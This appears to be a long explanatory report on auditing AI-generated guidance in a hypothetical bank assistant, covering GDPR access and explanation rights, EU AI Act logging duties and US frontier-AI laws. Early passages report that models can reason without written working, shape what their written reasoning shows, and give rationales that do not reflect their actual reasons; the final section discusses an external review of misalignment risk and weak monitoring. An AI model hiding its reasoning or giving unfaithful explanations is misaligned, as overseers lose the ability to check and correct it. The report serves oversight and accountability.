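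This change discourages contradictions, which makes the explanations more useful to an acting model. But the reward depends only on whether the explanation matches the label, so it does not ensure that the explanation describes how the model reached that label. A model trained this way could choose a label for a bad reason and then write a good explanation for it. An auditor can therefore treat a contradiction between guidance and rationale as a sign that something went wrong, but she can infer very little from their agreement.

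Judges' reasons can be unreliable too. In the Mozilla.ai tests, FlowJudge marked an answer as dangerous for discouraging the user from seeking medical help, which the answer did not do. Glider criticised an answer for misusing names that did not appear in it. Invented details like these were more common when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. An auditor can catch them by checking the quoted facts against the log, but a reviewer who read only the verdict and the reason would probably accept them.

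A model's general statements about its own rules are no more reliable. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) compared four models' stated safety rules with their behaviour. In categories where all four had stated a clear rule, consistency ranged from 0.25 for a Llama model to 0.80 for OpenAI's o4-mini, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers penalised models for not stating clear rules, o4-mini's score fell to 0.57. Rewording the test prompts also lowered the models' refusal rates by 19 to 52 percentage points, so a model that seemed to follow a rule might do so only when the request was worded in a particular way.

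Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but recent findings make it less likely that an auditor will find the real reason there. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Deciding whether an ill customer should get a referral is much easier than solving those problems, so a generator may not need to write down any of its reasoning.

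OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Its study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training and some changes in model design improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can also make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor.

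The auditor can still test the rationale. She can first check that the customer reported a long illness and was in arrears. She can then replay the case several times with the illness in the message and several times with it deleted. If the generator writes "treat as vulnerable" nearly every time with the illness and rarely without it, the illness affected the guidance. If it does so equally often in both, the illness was not necessary for that guidance, even though the rationale cites it.

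## Accountability and explanation under the GDPR

If the bank operates in the European Union, the customer, as well as an auditor, can ask how it treated her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles her to see the data the bank holds about her and to get an explanation of some automated decisions. The bank must also be able to show that it handled her data properly, even if she never asks.

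The GDPR does not require fixed rules or identical outputs, so the bank may let a generator write new guidance for every customer, as in version B. Its duties are the same as under version A, but they are harder to meet with text that nobody approved in advance.

### Which duties apply and when

The bank is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Under the principles in Article 5(1), it must use data lawfully, fairly and openly, for stated purposes, and keep the data accurate and secure. It may use no more data than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following these principles and for being able to demonstrate that it does, a duty called accountability. The other articles turn these duties into more specific tasks.

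| Article | When it applies | What it means for version B |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2) and 24 | Whenever the bank uses personal data | Have measures suited to the risk, and evidence that they work |
| 25 | During design and while the system runs | Limit what the generator reads and what the log keeps |
| 30 | To almost any organisation of the bank's size | Keep a written record of purposes, types of data, recipients and storage periods |
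| 35 | Before any use likely to pose a high risk to people | Assess the risks and the measures against them |
| 13 and 14 | When the bank obtains the data | Tell customers how it will use their data, including for automated decisions |
| 15 | When a customer asks | Give her a copy of her data and, for some decisions, an explanation |
| 22 | When a solely automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects | Have a legal ground for the decision, and usually let her ask for a person to review it |

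Data protection authorities have begun to explain how these duties apply to AI agents. The UK's authority, the ICO, published a short commentary in January 2026. Spain's, the AEPD, followed in February with the 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a column for privacy professionals, calls the AEPD the first authority in Europe to issue guidance this detailed on the subject. The AEPD advises that adding an agent changes the nature of the processing, so the controller has to assess the risks again under Article 24. In its view, whether an agent needs an impact assessment depends on what the agent is for. Version B almost certainly needs one, since Article 35 specifically covers systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects.

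In an assessment of version A, the bank could quote its arrears rule and explain why it is fair. For version B, it would have to describe the standing prompt, the fixed limits around the generator and the test results. Those results can only show that the rate of bad guidance is below some limit.

The AEPD worries about systems that behave differently each time, because this weakens audits and tests carried out before release. It suggests keeping the inputs, the intermediate data and the randomness settings so that somebody can repeat a decision. It presents this as an optional measure, so failing to reproduce a decision does not by itself break the law. The guidance is a little optimistic in blaming unrepeatable behaviour on poor control of the system. A bank could control its own data, prompts and settings perfectly and still get different text because of other requests on its provider's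 server.

### Recording AI uses by scenario

The Article 30 record describes a service in general terms and does not log individual cases, so nobody could use it to find out what guidance our customer received. The bank still has to decide how detailed to make the record. A single entry for "language model" would hide the difference between translating a memo and advising someone in debt, while an entry for every task would be unmanageable.

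Nonnemann and Kadlecová, in *How to track AI use and meet GDPR obligations effectively* (November 2026), recommend recording AI uses by *scenario*, a defined group of activities with similar risks and common rules. For example, an office support scenario might cover drafting, summarising and translating. Staff would not need separate approval for each task if they stayed within the scenario's limits and did not use sensitive data such as health information. Anything outside those limits would need its own assessment.

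Version B doesn't fit a general scenario of this kind, because customers tell the assistant about their health without being asked. The bank would need a separate scenario for customers in financial difficulty and a way to notice when a conversation moves from one scenario to another. A customer who asks about opening hours can describe a hospital stay in the next message, and the generator may start using that information before anyone has classified the case. A program could flag cases recorded under the wrong scenario by checking the guidance for words such as "ill" or "vulnerable", though it would miss less direct wording.

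### When guidance counts as a decision

Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The leading ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The case is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

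The court set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

- There must be a decision.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing.
- It must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way.

The Court of Justice found that the score itself could meet all three conditions. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a score plays such a "determining role", producing it counts as a decision, even if another company sends the refusal. Otherwise, the Court of Justice reasoned, the agency would owe people no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally would not have the information.

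The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

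Both versions of the bank's assistant probably come under Article 22. The GDPR's example of a solely automated decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, whether a fixed rule or a generator produced the refusal. It is less clear whether Article 22 covers the missing referral. The AEPD repeats earlier EU guidance that an effect may be significant if it changes a person's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. A sick customer who never hears about the specialist team could lose a real chance of help, but a court might well consider this effect too remote.

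SCHUFA matters more if the bank has an employee read the guidance and make the final decision. If the guidance is "offer no new credit", the employee's decision no longer looks solely automated. But if he follows the guidance almost every time, the guidance may itself count as the decision. The court based its conclusion on a factual finding about how lenders used the score (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023), so the bank would need figures on how often its staff depart from the guidance. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous on its own, because the employee may think the guidance is right. Asking staff to decide a sample of cases without seeing the guidance would show how much it influences them.

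The AEPD also lists what a human reviewer needs, including authority to change the result, training, independence and enough time for each decision. A reviewer who had to clear hundreds of cases an hour would not meet that standard.

If the bank keeps "no new credit after two missed payments" as a fixed rule outside the generator, generated guidance does not determine refusals under that rule. Article 22 would still apply to them, but the bank could explain them by quoting a rule that somebody approved.

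### The illness as a basis for the decision

Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 22(4) is stricter for automated decisions, which may be based on health data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the controller needs suitable safeguards.

In version A, the customer's illness has no effect on the refusal, because the rule depends only on missed payments. The bank still stores her message, so it needs a legal ground for holding the health data in it. Version B uses the illness to decide how to treat her. The bank could argue that it refused credit because of the arrears and used the illness only to choose the tone and the referral. That may be true, but one line of guidance covers the refusal, the tone and the referral, and its wording doesn't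 show which fact led to which instruction.

The bank could test this argument by replaying the case with the illness deleted. If the generator then ruled out new credit less often, the bank would have evidence that it had refused a customer credit partly because she was ill, which is among the worst results it could find. Moving the credit decision to a fixed rule avoids this risk.

The bank can't get explicit consent to use health data before it knows that the message contains any. Before passing the message to the generator, a program could detect the mention of illness and ask the customer whether she wants the bank to take it into account. This would slow the conversation, and some customers would say no and lose the referral, but it would give the bank a clear record.

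In July, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI. According to law firm Reed Smith's summary, *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, collecting sensitive data incidentally is not automatically unlawful, but the controller needs concrete safeguards that it can demonstrate. This is only an analogy for version B, because a model developer who scrapes a page that mentions someone's illness does not then decide how to treat that person.

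### The procedure actually applied

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU clarified what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment found that she could not afford it. The agency then gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her an adequate explanation, and the dispute over what it still had to tell her went to the CJEU.

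An expert appointed by another Austrian court thought that CK should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores covering a year, so that she could check the result. The CJEU instead held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the system used and how. A controller must provide it even if its system is complicated.

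The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For version A, the bank could do this by reading its own rule, which would not have applied if there had been one missed payment instead of two. For version B, the bank would have to replay altered messages through the original model. If the provider had withdrawn that model, the bank could no longer give the simplest kind of explanation the court had in mind.

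The court also ruled that a controller that considers some of the information a trade secret, or finds that it contains other people's data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude trade secrets from access altogether. So the bank could object to giving our customer its whole standing prompt, but it could not use that objection to refuse all explanation. An authority could also compare her guidance with that of other customers in arrears, which she could not do herself without seeing their data.

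### Whether the stored guidance is an explanation

Neither ruling concerned generated text, so it is unclear whether a bank could meet its duty by handing over guidance such as "treat as vulnerable, offer no new credit, refer to specialist".

There is a good case that the guidance could serve as the explanation. It is short and in plain English, as the court requires, and it concerns only this customer. The generator wrote it before the reply, so the bank did not invent it later to defend itself. Under the EU guidelines that the court cited, controllers should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it, and the log also contains a rationale.

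But "offer no new credit" is the result the customer wants explained, and the guidance does not show which data led to it or what would have changed it. The rationale includes her illness and her arrears, but a generator's stated reason is weak evidence of what produced the guidance. The word "actually" raises another problem. If the guidance was advisory, the acting model may have ignored it, and its standing rules may have led to the refusal. CK's case began similarly, with an account that did not match the assessment the agency had used.

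If a program enforced the policy by checking every action, the policy certainly applied to the customer. But most customers would find a policy written as Python functions no easier to understand than a formula, so the bank would have to translate it into plain language. If a model wrote the translation, the bank would also have to check that it was accurate.

The bank would therefore probably need more than the stored guidance. Adding the facts the generator used, the criteria in its standing prompt and a test of what would have changed the result would probably be enough. The law does not seem to require an account of what happened inside the model's weights. But without the stored guidance the bank would be in a much weaker position, because it would have to guess at the procedure or generate a new text and present it as the old one.

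### The customer's access request

Suppose the customer writes in October to ask for her data and the reason for the refusal. Under the GDPR, the bank normally has a month to reply. The bank finds her record in the log and reads it.

| Part of the record | What she would probably get | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Her message, account record and the reply | A copy | They are her personal data |
| The guidance and rationale | A copy | The bank's system wrote them about her |
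| The generator's standing prompt and the standing rules | The criteria that mattered in her case | They apply to everyone, and the full text may be a trade secret |
| Model versions, temperature and seed | Nothing, unless she asks | They would not help her understand the decision |
| The specialist team's calendar | Nothing | It isn't about her |

The guidance counts as the customer's personal data even though she did not supply it. In CK's case, the CJEU treated the agency's profile of CK as something she could obtain through her right of access. "Treat as vulnerable" is likewise information about an identifiable person. On its own, it may not reveal anything about the customer's health, since a bank may also regard someone as vulnerable after a divorce or because she reads poorly, but it plainly does when it appears next to the rationale "Customer reports a long illness".

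The bank then has to write the explanation. If its tests support each statement, the letter might include this:

> We used your payment record and your message, including what you told us about your illness. Our software gave the assistant this instruction: "treat as vulnerable, offer no new credit, refer to specialist". We tested what would have changed that instruction. With one missed payment instead of two, the software usually allowed the assistant to consider your request. Without the mention of your illness, it still ruled out new credit but usually did not suggest the specialist team. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

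This is a better explanation than most people get from a lender, and much of it comes from tests the bank ran after she complained. In those tests, the bank runs her health information through the generator again, perhaps hundreds of times, so it needs to justify that use too. It could reduce the intrusion by first removing her name and account number.

Reading the instruction may upset her. She may not think of herself as vulnerable, and the generator may have been wrong. The AEPD warns that an agent without proper controls can infer new categories of data about people, including sensitive ones. For example, a generator might take muddled sentences as a sign of dementia. The customer could use her right under the GDPR to have the bank correct inaccurate data. The bank should add the correction to the record and stop using the old label, but leave the original guidance legible so that the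 log still shows what the acting model received.

A bank that expects customers to read the guidance may instruct its generator to write more tactfully. Some tact is reasonable, but an auditor would learn very little from guidance such as "apply standard care pathway B", and the customer would learn even less.

### Keeping evidence and deleting it

The log that helps the bank meet Article 5(2) is also a large store of personal data. Suppose, as before, that the service handles a million cases a day and that one customer in 500 has missed payments and mentions an illness. Six months of full records would then include

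1,000,000 ÷ 500 × 183 = 366,000

messages from people who were both ill and in debt. A thief or a curious employee could do a lot of harm with them. The AEPD treats logs as both a safeguard and a danger for this reason. They allow audits and deter abuse, but they can also become a form of surveillance, or tempt a company to reuse the data for training.

Data minimisation means keeping what a purpose requires rather than as little as possible. Showing how an automated decision came about is a legitimate purpose, but nobody knows in advance which of the million cases will lead to a complaint.

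**Redaction** works well for names, addresses and account numbers, which an auditor seldom needs to judge whether guidance was suitable. It works badly for the illness, because if the bank replaced "ill since the spring" with "personal circumstances", the auditor could not tell whether the referral was justified, and a replay would use a different message from the original. Redaction software also makes mistakes, and it may remove a detail that later proves important.

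Keeping records only briefly limits the damage from a leak, but disputes can last for years. OQ complained to the German authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. SCHUFA told the court that it had already erased the score in question. A bank that deleted everything after 30 days would have nothing to show a customer who complained after two months, and deleting records soon after automated decisions could look like an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Keeping everything for five years would also be hard to defend. The bank could set a fixed period for ordinary cases and suspend deletion when a customer complains or asks for her data.

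The customer may ask the bank to erase her record before that period ends. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for data that a controller needs to establish or defend a legal claim. The bank could rely on this exception if a dispute was likely, but it could hardly do so for all 366,000 records. If the customer needs the record for her own claim, she can instead ask the bank to keep it but restrict its use.

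**Separated storage** loses the least evidence. The bank can store the messages and guidance under a code, while a different team keeps the key linking codes to customers in a separate place. Reviewers can then judge the guidance without knowing which customer it concerns. The AEPD similarly suggests that when a model serves several purposes, its own log should record only where a request came from and its type, while each service logs the content under its own rules. Otherwise, one provider could build a detailed picture of a person from her bank, employer and insurer.

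Dai and colleagues used a provider's stored copies of model calls to confirm that their own second log was accurate. Auditors lose that check if the provider stores no content, and the bank has to run its own independent logging program. This trade-off seems justified for health data, provided the bank actually sets up the second log.

Separation does not make the records anonymous, because a message about a rare disease and a job at a small local firm may identify its writer without a name. The hash chain complicates deletion, because removing an old entry breaks the chain. But if each record has its own encryption key, as in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the bank can make a record unreadable by destroying its key, which leaves the chain intact. The hash should cover the encrypted text. If it covered the original text, anyone could guess a short phrase such as "treat as vulnerable"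 and check whether its hash matched.

The bank could sensibly combine these methods by storing identities separately from the start, keeping full records for a period it can justify, and then deleting most of them. It could keep a random sample, with identifying details removed, so that auditors can compare one year's guidance with the next. It would need to set the retention periods in advance and record its reasons, because accountability also covers decisions about deletion.

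### Evidence held by several firms

The bank may not have all the evidence. It might rent the generator from one company and the acting model from another, and use a third company's software for account records. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), argue that EU law is getting better at identifying who has the legal duty, but that the organisation with the duty often lacks the evidence to fulfil it. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the configuration, or any processing that changed the answer afterwards. Suppliers also update hosted models, so a system that passed its tests in spring may behave differently by autumn.

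In version B, the bank could therefore have a copy of the guidance and still be unable to explain it. The generator's provider might have added hidden instructions, or a filter that removed a sentence about illness before the text reached the bank. The bank's log would correctly show what the bank received, but an investigator would blame the generator for an omission the filter caused.

The bank still has to answer the customer. The AEPD advises controllers to document how data flows between the companies and what role each has under data protection law. A provider that handles customers' data only on the bank's behalf is a *processor*, and the GDPR requires the bank and the provider to have a contract. The contract can oblige the provider to record version changes, keep the configuration for a stated period and hand over evidence when the bank receives a request. A small bank may have little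 power to negotiate these terms with a large AI company. The AEPD notes that providers of online services often change their terms unilaterally, and it expects controllers to keep reviewing those terms.

A provider could have duties of its own if it did more than follow the bank's instructions. For example, a company might combine data from many lenders and sell them a line of guidance about each applicant. If lenders refused credit almost every time the guidance advised it, the company would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. The applicant could then ask the company directly how it had produced the guidance, which would close part of the gap that Jankov and Piernot describe. More commonly, the provider is only a processor. If it refuses to share evidence, the bank cannot prove what it did, even though Article 5(2) puts the burden of proof on the bank.

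### The proposed amendments

Some of these duties may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. A companion proposal on the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the part that would amend the GDPR has moved more slowly. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reported on 12 October that it had not reached *trilogue*, the final negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states.

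The Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that governments had agreed their position. The privacy campaign group noyb had by then analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments for its *Ranking* of Parliament members' positions. A 17 November report listed on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned. The bank therefore has to answer our customer under the existing GDPR.

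Two of the Commission's proposals would affect audits of generated guidance. One would treat information as personal only for organisations that can reasonably identify the person behind it. An outside auditor who received coded records without the key might then fall outside the GDPR, making logs easier to share. But White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition and add standards for replacing names with codes. The change may also matter less than it appears, since Rijo notes that the CJEU had already ruled in September 2025 that coded data is not necessarily personal in every case or for everyone. The log would remain personal data for the bank either way, because the bank has the key.

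The other proposal would let controllers refuse access requests they judge abusive, or charge for them. Its effect would depend largely on how the final text defines abuse. People often use access requests to gather evidence for a dispute, as Uber drivers have done to defend their rights at work. The netzpolitik.org report describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the Commission's plans would weaken employees' data protection rights. If a bank could treat such a request as abusive, a customer who suspected she had received bad guidance might have no practical way to see it. Under version A, she could at least ask what the rule was, and the bank could tell her without opening her file.

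## Logging, documentation and audit duties in AI law

The GDPR applies whatever software the bank uses to handle a customer's data. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the software itself. Its heaviest duties apply to *high-risk systems*, which are AI systems in categories the Act lists. Annex III includes systems meant to evaluate whether a person is creditworthy. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives the example of credit scoring that stops people from getting a loan.

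Version B's generator reads an account record and writes "offer no new credit", so it almost certainly falls into this category. Version A probably does too, since a model applies the arrears rule. The classification is less clear if an ordinary program makes the credit decision and the generator handles only tone and referrals. The bank could then argue that neither part is high-risk, because the Act does not count a program as AI if it only carries out rules written by people, and it classifies AI systems by their intended use. This design would make the credit decision easier to audit, but it might free the bank from any duty under the Act to log the guidance.

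### When the duties start

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The bank's were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force and postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the bank's, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Rijo reports that the Commission wanted the dates to depend on when technical standards were ready, but Parliament insisted on fixed ones.

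Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act as too demanding on high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". That is fair as far as audit duties are concerned, because the amendments did not change the articles on logging, human oversight and substantial modification.

A bank that launches version B before December 2027 may avoid the duties for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. This gives the bank a reason to launch early and then change the system as little as possible. If the bank rents the model that generates its guidance, though, the provider will eventually withdraw that model, and replacing it could count as a significant change.

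### Which duties reach the guidance

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that builds version B for its own use is both provider and deployer.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. People must be able to use the log to identify situations that could create a risk or lead to a substantial modification, and the provider and deployer must be able to use it to monitor the system. The Act sets minimum log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It sets none for credit systems, and it does not specify whether the text of generated guidance is part of an event.

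The bank could therefore claim to comply by logging only the time, the model versions and the outcome of each case, but this argument seems weak because the log is supposed to reveal threats to fundamental rights, among other risks. Such a threat could arise if the generator treated ill customers worse than others, and an investigator could hardly detect that pattern, or find its cause, without the guidance. This is an inference from the purpose of Article 12, and a bank's lawyers could dispute it.

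Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires. Both duties apply only to what the software recorded. If it never recorded the guidance, an institution has no record of it to keep, and any breach would be of Article 12, which requires systems to be capable of logging events automatically.

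The technical documentation required by Article 11 covers the system as a whole. The provider has to write it before the system goes into use and keep it up to date. Annex IV requires it to include the system's general logic, main design choices and expected output, as well as signed and dated test reports. This probably covers the generator's standing prompt and trial results, but it does not cover the guidance generated for live customers. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, so a bank that deleted its logs after six months could later show how its generator was supposed to work but not what guidance the generator had produced for any customer.

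The Act already let small and medium-sized companies supply this documentation in a simplified form. The amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", which Rijo describes as firms with fewer than 750 staff. A company of that size selling guidance generators to banks can now use it, so an auditor might start with a less detailed description of the generator, the part that most needs explaining.

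Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They don't have to read every piece of guidance, which would be impossible at a million cases a day, but the guidance may be the best evidence they have. An employee who sees that it did not account for the customer's illness has a reason to intervene, while the reply alone might look polite. The design must also help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Guidance in fluent English with a plausible rationale could easily make that bias worse.

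Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 applies even if an employee made the final decision based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. If a loan officer read "offer no new credit" and then refused an overdraft, the customer could ask what part the system played. The bank could not answer accurately without the guidance, but Article 86 does not entitle the customer to a copy.

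The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems does not apply until December 2027, so a customer who relied on Article 86 today would probably fail.

### Whether new guidance changes the system

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider has to complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For a credit system, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. Under Article 43(4), the provider needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(23) defines. In outline:

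substantial modification = change after release AND not planned in the first assessment AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose changed)

This works well for version A, because the provider assesses a system with one arrears rule and anyone can see when the bank edits the rule. In version B, the acting model gets new instructions with every message. If each set of instructions counted as an unplanned change, the bank might need a new assessment for every customer, which would make the system illegal in practice. If none counted, the system's behaviour could move far from what the provider assessed.

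No court has yet applied these provisions to generated guidance, so what follows is legal analysis. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and these could settle some of the open questions.

The bank's best argument is that the guidance is an output. A credit-scoring system gives different people different scores without changing, and version B gives them different guidance using the same weights and standing prompt. But the guidance also serves as an instruction to the acting model. If an employee rewrote that model's standing rules, most lawyers would call it a change to the system, and it is not obvious why instructions written by a model should be treated differently.

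How long the text lasts seems a good way to decide between these arguments. Version B's guidance governs only one reply, so it looks like an output. The rules that Lattice writes for itself apply to every later conversation, so a revision to them looks like a change. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Lattice's operator could not describe the wording of future rules, but it could describe limits on them, such as a list of rules the system may never delete and a test every revision must pass. "The system will improve its rules as necessary" would probably be too vague. It is also uncertain whether a model that rewrites its rules while its weights stay the same "continues to learn" in the Act's sense.

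Applied to likely events, the definition gives roughly these results:

| Event | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two customers get different guidance from the same generator | Expected behaviour | The system has not changed |
| The same message gets different guidance on a second run | Expected behaviour, if the assessment covered such variation | If it did not, the system may breach the Act's requirement to perform consistently |
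| The bank edits the standing prompt so that the generator may allow credit after two missed payments | Substantial modification | The change is unplanned and affects the assessment of risks |
| The provider replaces version 3.2 of the generator with version 4 | Depends on the first assessment | The assessment may have planned for upgrades and set tests for them |
| The bank starts using the generator to assess new loan applicants | Substantial modification | The intended purpose has changed |
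| A recession brings in different customers, and the guidance becomes harsher | Expected behaviour, but a matter for monitoring | The customers have changed, and the system has not |

A provider has a reason to describe the expected guidance as broadly as possible. If its documentation said that the generator "writes whatever guidance suits the customer", it could claim to have foreseen every text. A broader description needs more testing to support it, because the provider has to show that the system it describes meets the Act's requirements. But the provider judges its own tests, and a supervisor may not see a vague description until something has gone wrong.

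A more useful description would set limits that an auditor could check. The bank might state that the guidance never allows new credit after two missed payments and always includes a referral when a customer in arrears mentions illness. It might also give the failure rate that its tests could rule out. A single case outside these limits would look like a fault. A sudden rise in such cases after a provider's update would suggest that the system had changed.

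Article 12 requires a log that helps identify situations that may result in a substantial modification, which strengthens the argument for logging the text of the guidance. If guidance may vary only within the limits the provider assessed, someone must be able to check whether it stayed within them, and a log of times and version numbers would not show this.

### The missing standard on logging

Technical standards could settle what a log has to contain. If a company follows a *harmonised standard*, a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the company meets the legal requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and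 August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The others, including the one on logging, were still in development.

The recitals to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which explain why it was adopted, list the late standards as one reason compliance is more burdensome than expected. But because Parliament fixed the dates, the duties will start in December 2027 whether or not the logging standard is ready. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plans that providers use to monitor systems after release. A bank that waited until then for the template would have three months left to design its monitoring.

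The cautious choice for the bank is to log the full guidance now, because it cannot later record texts that its software has discarded. A standard could remove the doubt by requiring a record of any instruction that one model writes for another.

### Who can demand the records

A national financial supervisor will usually enforce the Act against a bank. The amendments gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but they excluded financial institutions' systems that financial supervisors already oversee. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to provide access and explanations, and to retain any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. If a large AI company builds a guidance generator into its own assistant, the Office could therefore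 order the company to preserve the guidance.

Under Article 25(4) of the amended Act, the provider of a high-risk system, here the bank, and a company that supplies a model for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Both can now be fined if they don't. This should make it easier for a small bank to demand version histories and stored prompts from a large AI company. But the duty covers only what the bank needs to comply, so the supplier could still refuse to hand over the guidance if Article 12 does not require it.

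### Three US state laws

American states have taken a different approach, regulating the companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

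None of these laws would help the bank's customer much. The bank is not a frontier developer, although the company that made its generator might be. California's law covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would not apply to a missing referral. An Illinois auditor would examine how the developer manages risks across the company and would have no reason to check what a generator wrote for one person in arrears.

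The audits could still help indirectly. A bank that rents its generator cannot inspect how the developer tests or monitors its models, but it might learn something about both from an independent audit. How much it learns depends on what the developer has claimed. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing may be premature, because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. An auditor can confirm that a company followed a vague framework without learning whether its models are safe.

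### What reviewers learned from withheld evidence

A recent review of Anthropic shows how much an outside reviewer's view can depend on what the company lets them see. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted risk report, in which it concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' *misalignment*, meaning goals or behaviour that their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, using only the internal version of the report.

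Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but did not reverse their conclusion about the overall risk.

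Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review. Jurkovic and colleagues call their work relatively lightweight, and one review of one company is limited evidence. Still, a set of examples changed their view, and a bank that showed its auditor only a policy and some averages would be withholding the same kind of evidence.

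Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish their evidence and conclusions. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

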